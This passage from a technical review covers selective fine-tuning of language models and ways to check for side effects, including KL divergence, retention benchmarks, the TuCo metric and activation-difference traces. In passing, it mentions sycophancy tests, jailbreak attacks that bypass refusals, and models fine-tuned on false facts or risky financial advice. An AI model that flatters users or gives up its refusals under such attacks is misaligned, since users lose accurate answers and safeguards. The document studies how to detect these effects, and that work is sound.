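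Besides rounding, the structure of the original model influences which weights change. Zhu and colleagues found that five runs from the same model, with different data and training methods, tended to change the same weights. When they rearranged the weights in some layers without changing what the model computed, this agreement fell to chance in those layers. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most of the changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues reported an even spread. It also found that more weights changed as training continued.

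Zhu and colleagues also tested choosing which weights to train before training began. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they trained only small weights and those outside each matrix's strongest patterns, about 70% of the total. The results closely followed those of full training. Training only the half of the weights most involved in those strong patterns gave much worse results, although earlier work had recommended this choice for supervised fine-tuning.

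Restricting training to a few weights can therefore work, but when unrestricted training happens to change only a few weights, that is poor evidence that a skill occupies a small, separate part of the network. It also doesn't explain why a model keeps its earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights and causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that the number of changed weights didn't reliably predict forgetting, while the amount of change in the model's outputs did.

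### How to check that nothing else changed

The simplest check for side effects is to run the original and updated models on the same unrelated text and average the KL divergence over all tokens. It needs no labels and can cover many subjects. But a rare, severe change may barely affect the average. If one token in 10,000 has a divergence of 5 and the others have none, the average is 0.0005, well below the 0.0026 reported for pinpoint tuning. The check also uses fixed text, so it misses cases where a small early change leads the model to write something different.

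Retention benchmarks test whether the model can still do particular tasks. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests and tests of mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge. A benchmark can miss a change even in the skill it tests. A model that scores 70% before and after training may have learned some answers and lost others, so a developer should compare the answers one by one. In programming, Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning tended to leave the model with a narrower range of solutions than LoRA did. A test that accepts any working program might not reveal this loss.

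Paired prompts can show whether a change in behaviour depends on the right feature of the prompt. To test for sycophancy, a developer could ask the same question with no user opinion, with a false one and with a true one. The false opinion should no longer sway the answer, and the other two answers should stay correct. The version with the true opinion would reveal a model that has simply learned to disagree. The test would still miss problems that appear only in contexts nobody thought to vary, such as the change of instruction that exposed errors in the SmolLM3 model.

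Developers can also compare what happens inside the two models. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to one response. At every layer, they take the fine-tuned model's vectors and pass them through both versions of the layer. The original layer's output is the pretraining part, P, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning part, F. They add up each part over all layers at the last token and calculate

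TuCo = ‖ΣF‖ / (‖ΣP‖ + ‖ΣF‖)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A score of zero means that the fine-tuning parts add up to nothing, and higher scores mean a larger contribution.

TuCo can reveal changes that the final output doesn't show. Consider a model with two layers and one number in its residual stream, which starts at 0. The original first layer adds 2, but fine-tuning changes this to 1. The second layer, which is the same in both models, adds 4 − x, where x is the number it receives. Both models therefore end at 4, so comparing only their final outputs would miss the change. But ΣP is 2 + 3 = 5 and ΣF is −1, so TuCo is 1/6.

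TuCo distinguished chat prompts from ordinary web text in most of the models tested. It also fell when attacks designed to bypass refusals succeeded, which suggests that those attacks reduce the influence of fine-tuning. After selective training, a developer would hope for high scores on prompts that involve the target behaviour and low scores elsewhere. The measure requires both models and about two forward passes, which is little enough compute to run it on many prompts.

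TuCo also has limitations. If fine-tuning adds something in one layer and removes it in another, the two contributions cancel in the sums. A change to an early layer can alter what later layers do, but TuCo attributes their output to pretraining if their own weights are unchanged. The score measures the size of fine-tuning's contribution but doesn't show whether it was harmful.

In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models trained on narrow data, including false facts and risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the texts, then translated these averages into words. For the model trained on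 financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts had nothing to do with finance.

An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that lacked them but could send 50 prompts to both models. The traces fit the earlier finding that much of what LoRA adds is the same for every input. If all the training examples share a subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time.

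Mixing in ordinary pretraining text mostly removed the traces. Adding one part ordinary text to ten parts training data reduced them considerably, but in Llama-3.2-1B it also weakened the false facts that the training was meant to teach. Minder and colleagues caution that other problems may remain after the traces disappear. Because the method averages over random text, it can miss a change that appears only after a rare cue. Training on broad chat data left little or no trace, even though it changes a model's behaviour greatly.

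### Larger models and practical use

Most circuit-level studies use models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The largest model in the circuit amplification experiments had 13 billion, and the Indonesian study, which had some of the best controls, used models with 1 and 3 billion. Pinpoint tuning was tested on models with up to 72 billion parameters, but its random control was reported for a 13-billion-parameter model. GRAFT's largest test used a 32-billion-parameter model.

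Widely used programs such as vLLM and SGLang already support LoRA. They can keep one copy of a model in memory and serve many adapters with it, so a company can offer many customised versions from one server. Training located components directly produces a changed set of weights for each version, unless the developer stores the changes separately.

Gnani.AI used a simple form of selective updating in its own model when it trained new vocabulary rows. It did not need to search for which parameters to train because it had just added those rows. Modular pretraining, by contrast, had been used only in research models when Roland and colleagues described it.
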